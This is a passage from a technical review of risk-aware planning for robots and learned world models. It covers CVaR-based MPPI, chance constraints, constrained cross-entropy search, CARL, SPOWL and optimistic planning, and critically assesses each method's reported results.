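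The simulated track was 0.6 metres wide and 10.9 metres long, with ten round obstacles on it. Each controller drove 100 laps as fast as it could under Gaussian disturbances, and ordinary MPPI got the same 307,200 rollouts per step as the risk-aware controller. The risk-aware controller had 80% fewer collisions at about the same lap time. It also had at least 50% fewer when the disturbances were uniform, or when the car had a 2% chance of a sudden jump at each step.

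In a hardware test, a 1/28-scale car drove ten laps with each controller. Collisions fell from 20.3 to 9.0 per lap, which is still far from safe driving. The average lap time rose about 4%, from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds.

Smaller values of q and lower thresholds mostly reduced collisions further, but the strictest combination (q = 0.1 with a threshold of 0.5) worsened overall performance. Yin and colleagues attribute this to how CVaR behaves under replanning, and suggest q = 0.3 with a threshold of 0.6.

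It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from CVaR. Ordinary MPPI ran all its rollouts in the noise-free model, so its costs did not reflect the disturbances. A planner that averaged the cost of the 300 disturbed rollouts would also have penalized some plans for passing too close to an obstacle, but the experiments did not include one.

The extra rollouts also need a fast processor. On a high-end graphics card, the controller ran at 44 steps per second with the 307,200 rollouts used in simulation. The paper's headline speed of about 80 steps per second is for a third as many rollouts.

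### One plan for fifty futures

The other remedy for a noisy tail estimate is to test every plan on the same random draws. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) use this method in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*. In their main example, a drone carries a payload of unknown mass past three obstacles of uncertain shape. The planner draws 50 samples of all the uncertain quantities, including the gusts for the whole flight, and uses the same samples throughout its search for one plan that works across all 50. The payload mass in each sample stays constant during the flight, like the model assigned to a TS∞ particle in PETS.

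For each sample i, the planner computes G(i), the deepest intrusion into an obstacle at any moment of the flight, which is negative if the drone stays clear. It then minimises the average control effort, subject to the CVaR of G being at most zero. Since CVaR is never below VaR, this constraint guarantees that the probability of a collision is at most q. It is stricter than a limit on collision probability alone, because clearance in the rest of the tail must offset any deep collisions there.

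Lew and colleagues take the worst moment of each flight before they apply CVaR, so the limit covers the whole flight. If they limited the risk at each moment separately, many small risks could add up to a large one.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the condition into a set of simple inequalities. With M samples, the planner has to find a threshold t and numbers y(1) to y(M) such that

y(i) ≥ 0, y(i) ≥ G(i) − t, and t + [y(1) + … + y(M)] / (qM) ≤ 0.

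If the distances to the obstacles vary smoothly with the plan, so do the functions in these inequalities, and a standard solver can use their gradients. A direct limit on the fraction of samples that collide has no useful gradient, because that fraction jumps whenever a sample crosses the edge of an obstacle.

Lew and colleagues tested the resulting plans on 10,000 fresh samples. The comparison method approximates the drone's state as Gaussian and limits the sum of the collision probabilities over all obstacles and times, which overstates the total risk. Each figure is a median over 30 runs, and cost means control effort:

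| Allowed risk (q) | CVaR: collisions | CVaR: cost | Gaussian: collisions | Gaussian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 48.3 | 3.9% | 54.5 |
| 30% | 11.7% | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |

A planner that ignored uncertainty had a control effort of 31.4 and collided in 73.8% of tests. At q = 10%, the CVaR planner used 72% more control effort but avoided most of those collisions.

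The Gaussian method's trade-off between safety and effort was no worse than the CVaR planner's. At q = 5%, it collided less often and used less effort. At q = 10%, it collided about as often as the CVaR planner did at 5% (2.3% against 2.1%), with an effort of 61.8 instead of 76.6. Lew and colleagues call the Gaussian method overly conservative, and its collision rate does fall further below the one the designer asked for. The CVaR planner's advantage is that it matches that rate more closely. Its weak result at q = 5% may come from the small sample, since the worst 5% of 50 samples is only two and a half samples.

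A simulated car also had to keep its distance from a pedestrian whose willingness to give way was unknown. When the car's planner ignored uncertainty, the car came too close in 53.1% of the tests. With CVaR at q = 5%, it came too close in 0.8% and used 26% more control effort. In a third simulation, a one-legged robot had to jump as far as possible over ground with uncertain grip. It made shorter jumps as q fell and kept its probability of slipping below q. A planner that assumed average grip violated the no-slip condition half the time.

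Toyota Research Institute's *Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Racing in Adverse Conditions* (2024), on which Lew also worked, applies the idea to a full-size car. A racing car corners close to the limit of its grip, so a controller whose model overestimates the grip will plan a corner the car can't take. The paper's controller plans with a set of vehicle models with different tyre parameters and puts a CVaR constraint on the plan. It drove a Lexus LC 500 reliably, while a controller that planned with a single model could lose control in adverse road conditions.

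The uncertainty here is mainly epistemic, because the tyres' grip on a given surface is fixed but unknown. As in the race between the small cars, the comparison changes two things, since the baseline had neither the CVaR constraint nor the range of models. Including low-grip models could by itself account for much of the improvement.

### Crowds

The disturbances in risk-aware MPPI affect only the robot's own motion. For a robot among people, most of the uncertainty is about where the people will go. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) adapts MPPI to this case. Its controller scores plans by collision probability instead of CVaR, so it does not distinguish a light brush from a hard impact.

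With 400 plans of 20 steps each, the controller needs 8,000 collision probabilities every time it replans. It saves computation by using the same samples for every plan. For each future step, it scatters 20,000 random points over the area the plans cover and computes once, at every point, how likely someone is to be there. It then estimates each plan's collision probability at that step from the points within the collision radius of the robot's planned position. The controller adds a penalty proportional to this probability, and a much larger one if the probability exceeds 5%.

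The test simulated a corridor with people walking in both directions, using 100 runs per setting. The baseline MPPI planned around each person's average predicted path. With 4 people in the corridor, risk-aware planning raised the success rate from 86% to 100%. With 12 people, it raised the success rate from 43% to 98% and lengthened the trip from 19.0 to 19.9 seconds. A different planner that also limited collision probability, but over the whole trajectory, succeeded in 96% of runs with 12 people and took 21.3 seconds. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from accounting for the uncertainty at all, while the choice between the two risk-aware methods mattered more for speed.

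The proportional penalty also accounts for some of the good results. A risk-neutral planner would apply the same penalty if it treated a collision as a fixed loss. Trevisan and colleagues partly attribute the results to the controller's continuing to reduce the collision probability even when it is below 5%. They did not test the proportional penalty and the 5% limit separately.

MPPI can also produce a dangerous plan after rejecting every dangerous sample, because it averages the remaining plans. If a person stands straight ahead, plans that pass on the left and on the right can both be safe, but their weighted average goes straight through the person. Trevisan and colleagues accept this because the controller executes only the first action before it replans, and by then one side usually looks better. A real robot had no collisions in a 65-second test with five people, though the estimated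 collision probability briefly reached 5.4%.

### Inserting a box into a slot it cannot see well

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of q in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, because they vary q within the same planner. A simulated robot arm has to push a box into a bookcase slot with 8.75 millimetres of room on either side. The camera's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 millimetres, so a plan aimed at the best estimate may well hit the shelf.

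The controller represents its uncertainty about the slot with 16 particles, each a possible position and width, and reweights them as new camera images arrive. It rolls out each of 64 plans against all 16 particles. A plan's score is its mean cost plus half the CVaR of its cost, plus a heavy penalty if the CVaR of its safety violation is above zero. The violation depends on the worst moment of the rollout and covers both clearance and contact force.

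| q | Particles in the tail | Successful insertions | Trials with outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 55% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 73% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 82% | 0% |

Setting q = 0.5 averages over only the worse half of the outcomes, although Enwerem and colleagues describe it as roughly risk-neutral. A fully risk-neutral planner would average over all of them (q = 1). With q = 0.05 and 16 particles, the score is the worst of the 16 predicted outcomes, so the best result in the table came from worst-case scoring.

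Here caution improved performance as well as safety, because hitting the shelf usually ruined the insertion. Worst-case scoring may work less well in tasks where the robot has to touch things to make progress.

However, each setting had only 11 trials, so the gap between 82% and 73% is one trial, and the gap between 82% and 55% is three. A baseline that planned with only the average slot position succeeded about half the time, but it also lacked both CVaR terms. Each control step took about 1.2 seconds to compute but was supposed to last 0.05 seconds, so the controller is about 24 times too slow for real-time use without faster simulation.

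The paper also proves a safety guarantee, which weakens quickly as the controller replans. If the CVaR of the violation is at most zero, a single plan is safe with probability at least 1 − q. Over T successive plans, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 1 − Tq. At q = 0.1, it reaches zero after ten plans, or half a second of control. The guarantee also assumes an exact solution, which 64 sampled plans and 16 particles do not provide.

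### Learning the distribution of returns

All these planners compute the tail from rollouts that end at the horizon, and the usual value network could add only an average cost beyond it. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the whole distribution. The paper uses rewards rather than costs, so the bad tail is the low end.

The network outputs a set of quantiles, such as the reward that 10% of outcomes fall below. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the prediction down until only about 10% of the observed rewards lie below it. Averaging the quantiles up to q gives the CVaR of the reward.

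The planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a plausible trajectory of future states remains. At each of the 20 denoising steps, RS-Diffuser nudges the trajectory in the direction that raises the predicted CVaR. A second network then computes the action that would lead from the current state to the next planned state. Because q affects only the nudges, a user can change it without retraining.

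Gong tested several values of q on a half-cheetah that sometimes received large penalties for running too fast. With training data from a moderately skilled policy, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the mean reward of the worst tenth of episodes from 271 to 305 and lowered the overall mean from 452 to 408. Across all three datasets, the overall mean fell by 1.2 to 1.3 points for each point gained in the worst tenth. Results varied a lot between random seeds, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the direction was the same every time.

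This is clearer evidence that caution can lower average reward than the paper's navigation tests, where the direct route to the goal crossed a hazardous region. RS-Diffuser mostly avoided that region and earned the highest reward both on average and across the worst outcomes. If the safer route also has the better average, a risk-neutral planner with accurate predictions would take it too, so the other methods may have failed more because their predictions were poor than because they didn't account for risk.

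A learned distribution moves the sampling problem to the training data, because the network can learn the probability of a rare crash only if enough recorded trajectories contain one. Each recorded reward also includes the effects of what the original policy did after the planned segment ended, so part of the predicted spread may come from behaviour the planner would not repeat.

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the distribution during the search. It modifies Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. This method grows a tree of possible actions and outcomes and simulates the promising branches most often. The usual version stores only the average reward of each action, while the modified version stores a distribution. One variant, CATSO, counts how often the reward falls near each point on a fixed grid. The other, PATSO,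 stores the observed rewards themselves and merges the closest pair when it runs out of space.

To choose which action to simulate next, the search randomly perturbs each action's stored distribution, computes its CVaR and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The perturbations and the bonus keep the search from dropping an action too early. The search then passes a single number up the tree, the average of the actions' CVaRs weighted by how often it tried each action. It therefore optimises a CVaR of later CVaRs, which generally differs from the CVaR of the total reward.

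Trinh and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations. For CATSO, the grid adds an error proportional to its spacing divided by q, so a smaller tail requires a finer grid.

They compared both variants with three searches that store averages, on five small problems with known rules. The numbers below are disasters per 200 test runs, and the standard search is UCT, the best-known of the three:

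| Problem | q | Standard search | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with a cliff | 0.05 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarded maze | 0.25 | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Repeated betting | 0.25 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Road network | 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Risky treasure | 0.25 | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |

CATSO did not reduce disasters on the road network, even though its estimate of the CVaR at the root of the tree was the most accurate of the five methods. PATSO avoided all disasters on the road network but went bankrupt more often than CATSO in the betting game.

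The most debatable result comes from the treasure problem, where the agent can take a safe reward of 2 or try for a treasure, which yields 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. The standard search tries for the treasure and fails in about 120 of 200 attempts, each counted as a disaster, but its average reward is about 194 per attempt. CATSO and PATSO take the 2. At q = 0.25, they would do so even if the treasure gave a reward of five million, because failures make up 60% of the outcomes and therefore fill the worst quarter.

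## Limiting the predicted chance of failure

CATSO and PATSO would avoid the treasure whether or not a failed attempt did any damage, because their scores depend only on the reward. Many designers worry about one kind of event, such as a drone hitting a wall, and don't mind being unsure how long the flight will take. They think the planner should predict the harmful event and ignore other uncertainty.

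The usual way to write this down is a chance constraint, which limits the predicted probability that a plan enters a forbidden state:

minimise expected cost, subject to P(plan enters a forbidden state) ≤ δ.

A 3% limit rules out Plan B, but a 10% limit permits it. Under the 10% limit, the planner chooses Plan B over Plan A because it is risk-neutral among the permitted plans. The drone with eight equally good landing patches is not penalized for its uncertainty, since no patch is forbidden.

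*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes chance constraints from budgets on expected safety cost, which are more common in reinforcement learning. The safety cost is often the number of time steps spent in violation. A plan with a 1% chance of spending ten steps in a forbidden area and a plan with a 10% chance of spending one step there both have an expected safety cost of 0.1. Only the first plan satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 5%.

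### Counting, penalising and ranking

A planner that uses particles can estimate the probability of failure as the fraction of particles that fail. With twenty particles, the estimate can only be a multiple of 5%, so a 5% limit allows one failure. A plan that really fails 10% of the time passes this test in 39% of cases, so CEM can again select plans that were just lucky.

A planner can also estimate the chance of failure with a formula instead of counting the particles that fail. RAZER fits a Gaussian to the particles, and *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) replaces MPPI's yes-or-no collision check with an approximate collision probability. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, also account for the robot's uncertainty about its own position.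 Their controller discards any rollout whose collision probability exceeds the limit at any time step, and penalizes the remaining rollouts in proportion to their collision probability.

The penalty and the limit can lead a planner to choose different plans. Suppose one plan costs 9, excluding the cost of a crash, and has a 4% chance of crashing, while another costs 9.5 and never crashes. A 5% limit permits both, so the planner takes the first. A penalty of 100 per crash adds 4 to the first plan's expected cost, so the planner takes the second. But a planner with only a penalty will accept any crash probability if the reduction in other costs is large enough. *LS3* (2021), a planner that works from camera images, tries to prevent this by giving very large negative rewards to trajectories that break a constraint.

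Constrained CEM, which Wen and Topcu introduced in 2018, avoids setting a price at all. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a version for planning with a learned model, which predicts a reward and a safety cost for each plan. Only CEM's selection step changes:

1. Call a plan feasible if its safety cost is within the limit.
2. If there are enough feasible plans to fill the surviving places, keep those with the highest reward.
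3. Otherwise, keep the plans with the lowest safety cost, whatever their reward.

The search first moves towards plans that satisfy the limit, then looks for a good one among them. The limit can apply to a failure probability or an expected safety cost.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared this kind of ranking with a large penalty. Simulated robots had to reach a goal without entering hazards or touching vases. An ensemble of four or five networks predicted the motion, and a separate classifier predicted violations. Each plan's safety cost came from the worst prediction in the ensemble at each step, so one network predicting a violation could make a plan infeasible.

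Over the first 10,000 training steps, the ranking method had 16 violations on the easier task for the simplest robot, compared with 184 for CEM with a penalty. On the harder version, it had 231 compared with 746. Across all four tasks, it reduced violations by 69% to 93%, though its reward was slightly lower. The results are averages over only three random seeds.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to what happens near a hazard. Suppose only 3 of 500 sampled plans are safe and the search keeps 12. With a penalty, it keeps the 3 safe plans and 9 unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones pull the next round's mean towards the hazard. Their method refits to the 3 safe plans alone. The version above would not do this, because it keeps a full set of plans even when few are feasible. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refitting only to safe plans, or from a difference in how the two methods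 discounted later violations, rather than from the ranking itself.

### When no plan is permitted

A planner with a hard limit needs a rule for when every plan breaks it. LS3 loosens its threshold by a fifth and restarts the search. *Towards Safe World Models* lists more cautious options, such as making smaller movements, taking another observation or handing control to a fallback system. It also recommends that evaluations report which rule the planner used.

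The way a planner handles constraints can decide whether the robot does anything useful. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-dimensional task in which a forbidden disk blocks the lane to the goal. The robot can reach the goal only by leaving the lane or crossing the disk. Constrained CEM did neither in 20 runs and never reached the goal, because standing still always satisfied both constraints. CEM with equal penalty weights of 0.5 reached the goal in all 20 runs but crossed the disk each time. Raising the weights to 5 made the planner stall in most runs.

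The paper's method, TierCEM, takes an ordered list of requirements and filters the sampled plans by each in turn. If a requirement would eliminate all the remaining plans, the search keeps those that violate it least and ignores everything lower on the list. When the list put progress towards the goal first, avoiding the disk second and staying in the lane third, the robot reached the goal in all 20 runs by leaving the lane, and never crossed the disk. Carefully chosen unequal penalties did equally well on this task, but the best weights changed with the task.

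With a learned world model, the ordering was less reliable. In a block-pushing task, TierCEM spent 10.4% of time steps in the forbidden region when avoiding it ranked above staying in the lane. Constrained CEM spent 0.4% there, but left the block almost twice as far from the goal. Stalling is the right choice if the forbidden region represents a person, though putting progress first is reasonable if it represents something like wet paint.

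### How bad the failure is

The standard objection to chance constraints is that they don't account for the severity of a failure. Majumdar and Pavone point out that once a cost exceeds the threshold, increasing it further has no effect on whether the constraint is met. For example, a 4% chance of scratching a door and a 4% chance of hitting a child both satisfy a 5% limit.

Advocates of chance constraints argue that they suit events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, rather than a range of costs. A designer can also set separate limits on the probability of scratches and of injuries. This works when there are a few distinct kinds of failure, but the damage from a collision also varies continuously with speed. To account for this, a designer can multiply the probability of a collision by its severity, or use CVaR.

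Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, took the first of these approaches in an early system with a learned collision predictor. Their robot had to collide with things to learn from its collisions, so they wanted the early ones to happen at low speed. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of actions and predicts the probability of a collision within the horizon, but not the robot's future positions or what the camera will see.

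The planner adds a collision cost to the ordinary task cost:

collision cost = L(m + k·s) × c × speed².

Here m is the average raw output of several networks, s is the standard deviation of those outputs, k sets the degree of caution and c sets the penalty for a collision. The function L(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−y)) turns a raw output into a probability. If m is −3 and s is 0, the collision probability is 4.7%. If s is 2 and k is 1, it rises to 27%, so the robot slows down. Because s measures only uncertainty about whether the robot will collide, not knowing the colour of the next room adds no penalty unless it makes the collision prediction less certain.

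In simulation, a drone that ignored this uncertainty learned to fly at nearly the desired speed but crashed at high speed while learning. With k above zero, its crashes were slower, although too much caution reduced its final performance. Kahn and colleagues also tried replacing k·s with a constant. Small constants made the drone no safer, and a large one made it safer but much slower, which suggests that the uncertainty estimates contained useful information about the surroundings. Raising the penalty c alone did not make training safer.

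A real car with the uncertainty term had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as one without it. Each setting had only two complete experiments. A real drone with the term also crashed less, but took longer to approach its target speed.

### CARL: low rewards or catastrophes

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) compared two places to measure risk within the same planner. Their system, CARL, first trains where failures are harmless, such as in a simulator, and then has to adapt to a new environment where failures matter. They liken this to an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly at first because the car might be wider or brake differently.

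CARL trains one PETS ensemble across many versions of a task. In half-cheetah, for example, each training episode disables a random joint of the running robot. The networks' input doesn't identify the disabled joint, so their predictions have to cover several possibilities. In the new environment, a joint that was never disabled in training stops working. CARL plans cautiously there and keeps training the ensemble on the new data, which narrows the predictions.

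Zhang and colleagues call this uncertainty epistemic, but a network whose inputs don't show which joint is disabled can also represent the variation as random noise. A planner that separates epistemic uncertainty from noise could then misclassify the variation, as with Feng and colleagues' hidden fridge.

The two versions of CARL score plans as follows:

- The reward version averages the worst half of the particles' predicted rewards. With costs in place of rewards, this is CVaR at q = 0.5.
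- The catastrophe version keeps the average reward over all the particles and subtracts λ times a predicted catastrophe score.

Each network also predicts the probability that the next state will be catastrophic. At each step, the planner computes the share of networks whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold β, set at 0.5. The catastrophe score is the sum of these shares over the horizon. If two of five networks exceed the threshold at one step and none does at the others, the score is 0.4. The score's weight, λ, is 10,000 times the number of networks, so even one network exceeding the threshold at one step outweighs any likely gain in reward.

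Zhang and colleagues derive the penalty from a limit on the sum of the catastrophe probabilities along the plan. Because the sum can overstate the total risk, this limit is stricter than a chance constraint with the same threshold. But replacing each network's probability with a yes-or-no vote weakens the link between the penalty and the limit. If all five networks predict a 40% chance of catastrophe, none exceeds the 50% cutoff, so the planner counts the step as safe.

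The main baseline used the same kind of pretrained model and went on training it, but planned for the ordinary average reward. In half-cheetah, where a catastrophe meant the robot's head touching the floor, the catastrophe version reached a reward of about 1,400, the baseline nearly 1,200 and the reward version 750. The catastrophe version also had the fewest catastrophes. (These figures are the best reward reached during ten adaptation episodes, averaged over ten random seeds, so they say little about a typical episode.)

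In another task, a simulated hand had to rotate two balls in its palm without dropping them. The test balls were mostly larger than those in training. The reward version dropped them more often than the baseline, while the catastrophe version dropped them less often at all six sizes tested.

The reward version therefore differs in what it penalises, not just in how cautious it is. It probably did poorly on half-cheetah partly because pretraining episodes continued after the head touched the floor, whereas episodes in the new environment ended. The pretraining data gave the model no examples of a fall cutting off all later reward, so averaging the worst half of its predictions could penalise slow running as much as falling.

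This explanation does not fit the ball task, where dropping the ball brought a large negative reward and ended the episode in training too. The planner in that task used only three networks, each making deterministic predictions, so the worst half may have been too crude an estimate of the tail. The experiments also did not test smaller values of q. The failure of this tail score therefore does not show that every tail score would fail.

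When rewards did reflect the danger, the reward version did well. In a task where a cart balances a pole, both versions achieved higher returns than the other methods with the longest pole, mainly by delaying the fall. In the driving task, only the catastrophe version got the widest car around the corner. It drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while the ordinary planner clipped the corner. The catastrophe version did slightly worse than the alternatives on cars and poles like those in training.

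The comparison suggests that a risk score should be computed on a quantity that measures the harm. It is weaker evidence against averaging, because the catastrophe version keeps the average reward and adds a very large penalty for predicted failure, much as someone who favors averaging would recommend. The catastrophe version's networks were also the only ones trained on labels marking catastrophic states. An ordinary planner with those labels in its reward might have closed much of the gap.

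A stricter threshold did not reliably make CARL safer. When β was 0.25, the car often did not turn because almost any movement was predicted to be dangerous, and it sometimes hit an edge of the road that it had not encountered in training. The middle setting of 0.5 gave the best results overall.

### Limits in recent world-model planners

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) adds safety costs to TD-MPC2. Its agent, SPOWL, learns to predict the safety cost of each step and the total cost expected beyond the planning horizon. SPOWL limits an expected cost rather than the probability of failure.

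They found a fixed limit hard to set. If the planner counts only violations within its three-step horizon, allowing one per plan could permit about 70 in a 200-step episode. If it also counts violations predicted beyond the horizon, those predictions are so high early in training that hardly any plan meets the limit, and the agent learns little until they fall.

SPOWL compares plans with those proposed by its trained policy. A plan has to match or beat the policy's average on both predicted reward and predicted safety cost, and the agent falls back on the policy if the search finds nothing better. The planner itself has no absolute limit on predicted safety cost, so it depends on the policy, which SPOWL trains against a strict safety budget.

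The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode after five million training steps. SafeDreamer is an earlier world-model agent that uses constrained CEM.

| Task | TD-MPC2: reward / safety cost | SafeDreamer: reward / safety cost | SPOWL: reward / safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
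| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |

On PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to a goal past hazards, SPOWL reduced the safety cost by 97% and the reward by only 2%. The reward fell by half on PointGoal2 and by more than two thirds on PointButton1. These tests were all in simulation, and SPOWL still violated its constraints early in training.

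### When the predicted probability is wrong

A chance constraint is reliable only if its predicted probabilities are accurate. According to Serfling and colleagues, overconfident predictions cause a robot to collide more often than its limit allows, while underconfident predictions may cause it to freeze because every route looks dangerous.

Extreme underconfidence can have the opposite effect, known as probability dilution. Suppose a robot would hit a person standing anywhere within a patch of 0.5 square metres. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in a 5-square-metre area that includes the patch, the collision probability is 10%, and a 5% limit stops the robot. If the area is 100 square metres, the probability falls to 0.5% and the robot drives on. Greater uncertainty about the person's position makes the constraint easier to satisfy, whereas it would increase a penalty on the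 spread of predicted positions.

One remedy is to add a margin based on measured errors. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to recognise forbidden states in a latent world model. They test it on held-out images of known violations and raise its threshold until it wrongly accepts no more than a chosen fraction of them. They bound the model's prediction errors in a similar way, and the planner keeps every state within that bound of the predicted one inside the permitted region.

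In a simulated task where two robot arms moved a rope around an obstacle, this planner was safe in every trial and successful in 89%. Two versions that used the same classifier without margins for prediction error were safe in 69% and 78% of trials. The planner follows gradients instead of sampling plans, but the margins do not depend on that choice. The guarantee holds only if the errors during operation resemble those in the calibration data.

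All of these predictors need examples of failure. CARL and the method of Nath and colleagues get them from simulators, which can label any state without risk, but Kahn and colleagues had to let their robots collide to collect them. Failures are usually rare even when they are available, and Liu and colleagues warn that a classifier can then score well by labeling every state safe. They stored safe and unsafe examples separately so that they could control the ratio between them during training.

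Labels do not help if the model's state leaves out whatever makes a situation dangerous. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that controllers can behave unsafely in that case. For example, hot and cold pans may look the same in an ordinary camera image. A classifier with a strict enough threshold will then make the robot avoid both, and one with a looser threshold will sometimes let it touch a hot one.

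## When caution hurts: the case for favouring uncertain plans

A robot that avoids every pan that might be hot can't cook, so some researchers give uncertain plans better scores instead of worse ones. They do this for two reasons. First, a planner that searches only a few hundred plans may overlook a good one unless the score gives credit for a possible success. Second, a system with a poor model can learn a better one only by going where its predictions are uncertain.

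### Pushing a block with an uncertain model

The search argument rests mainly on one small experiment in *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization* (Esteban, Li and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used a simulated task called Push-T, in which a ball has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The search method, predictive sampling, is even simpler than CEM. At each step it samples 128 half-second plans around the current one and keeps only the one with the best score.

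The planner was not given the exact friction, masses or motor strength, so it ran each plan in up to 64 randomised versions of the simulator and scored the plan by the mean, highest or lowest of the resulting costs. The chosen actions then ran in a separate "true" version drawn from the same distribution. Each of the 20 trials lasted seven seconds and had its own starting position and true version.

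Scoring by the best model gave the lowest or nearly the lowest cost throughout, and worked best with about 16 models. Scoring by the worst model generally gave the highest cost, and the block often stalled far from its target. Scoring by the mean fell in between. These costs come from the executed motion, so the advantage of best-case scoring was not merely a result of more optimistic predictions.

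Esteban and colleagues illustrate the difference with two plans, each tested in three models. A risky push has a cost of 1, 8 or 9, depending on the model, while the other plan has a cost of 4 in all three.

| Scoring rule | Risky push | Consistent plan | Planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 4 | Consistent plan |
| Worst model | 9 | 4 | Consistent plan |
| Best model | 1 | 4 | Risky push |

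If the three models are equally likely, the risky push is the wrong choice on average predicted cost. It can help only through its later effects. Esteban and colleagues argue that a successful push brings the block closer to a position from which later searches work better, but half-second rollouts are too short to include that benefit. A planner with a longer horizon, or with a good estimate of the cost beyond its horizon, might choose the push without any optimism.

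### How the minimum widens the target

Most random pushes miss the block or barely move it, so most plans have nearly the same cost. The cost is low only in a narrow region where the ball makes useful contact, and a change in friction or mass shifts that region slightly. Scoring plans by their minimum cost across the models widens the region, because a plan has to fall inside it in only one model, while scoring by the maximum shrinks it to the plans that fall inside it in every model.

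If each plan that the search draws has a 1% chance of landing in the region, at least one of 128 draws lands there 72% of the time. That chance rises to 86% if the minimum widens the region by half, and falls to 47% if the maximum halves it.

The same reasoning can explain why worst-case scoring did worse with more models. If a push has a 90% chance of working in a randomly drawn model, it has a 66% chance of working in every model when there are 4, but only a 0.1% chance when there are 64.

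Scoring plans by their mean cost hinders the search less than scoring them by their maximum cost. If a failed push has no higher cost than standing still, a plan that works in one model out of three has a better mean than a plan that works in none, so averaging finds the region as easily as taking the minimum does. Taking the minimum, or best-case scoring, has an advantage over the mean only when a failed push is worse than standing still, as in the example with costs of 8 and 9. Best-case scoring can also hide the most reliable push, because a plan that works in one model can score as well as a plan that works in all of them.

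Esteban and colleagues call their work "extremely preliminary". They tested one search algorithm on one task, without hardware. They offer the widening of the low-cost region as a hypothesis, illustrated with an invented one-dimensional cost function. The task also suits optimism, because if the ball misses, the block stays where it was and the controller plans again a moment later. Best-case scoring would be a poor choice if the same push could knock a glass off the table, because it would rank Plan B above Plan A however bad a crash would be.

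### Other cures for missed contact

Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, ran Push-T on a real robot arm. MPPI had the same difficulty with contact and often avoided touching the block. But predictive sampling made contact aggressively and then overshot, which is a reason to doubt that more optimism would have helped it.

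The best method in Dierking and colleagues' six hardware trials changed how the planner searched but kept the same scoring. It added samples from across the whole range of controls to the usual ones around the current plan, so it was less likely to miss the narrow region. In a separate hardware test, averaging costs over eight models also improved the block's final position. The models differed in how close the arm had to come before contact began. Dierking and colleagues did not test best-case scoring, but their results show that a planner can overcome missed contact while remaining risk-neutral.

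Where costs are smooth, there is no narrow region to find, and optimism can do harm. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (Sasfi, Padoan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller for linear systems that plans for the most favourable outcome within a confidence region around its prediction. Larger control inputs make the prediction less certain, which enlarges the region. The controller can therefore choose larger inputs simply because they let it assume a better outcome.

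Fixing the size of the region stops this, but Sasfi and colleagues warn that the remaining optimism "can severely degrade performance" when the region is large. They prove that a common form of data-enabled predictive control, which plans directly from recorded trajectories, is optimistic in the same way. Increasing the controller's penalty on departures from the average prediction makes it less optimistic, and earlier experiments had found that this improved its performance.

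### Going where the data are missing

The learning argument would hold even if the search were perfect. A planner collects data only along the plans it chooses, so if its model wrongly predicts that a good route is bad, it may never take that route and never collect the data that would correct the model.

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) demonstrates this with a simulated pendulum that is rewarded only near the upright position and penalised for all effort. Early in learning, most plausible models predict that an attempted swing-up will fail. An attempt would bring a certain penalty for a doubtful reward, so a planner that averages over the models leaves the pendulum hanging.

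Their algorithm, H-UCRL, lets the planner choose which plausible prediction to believe. At each step of a rollout, the model supplies a mean prediction μ for the next state and an epistemic standard deviation σ. The planner picks a real action and also a number η between −1 and 1 for each state variable, and it predicts

next state = μ + βση + noise,

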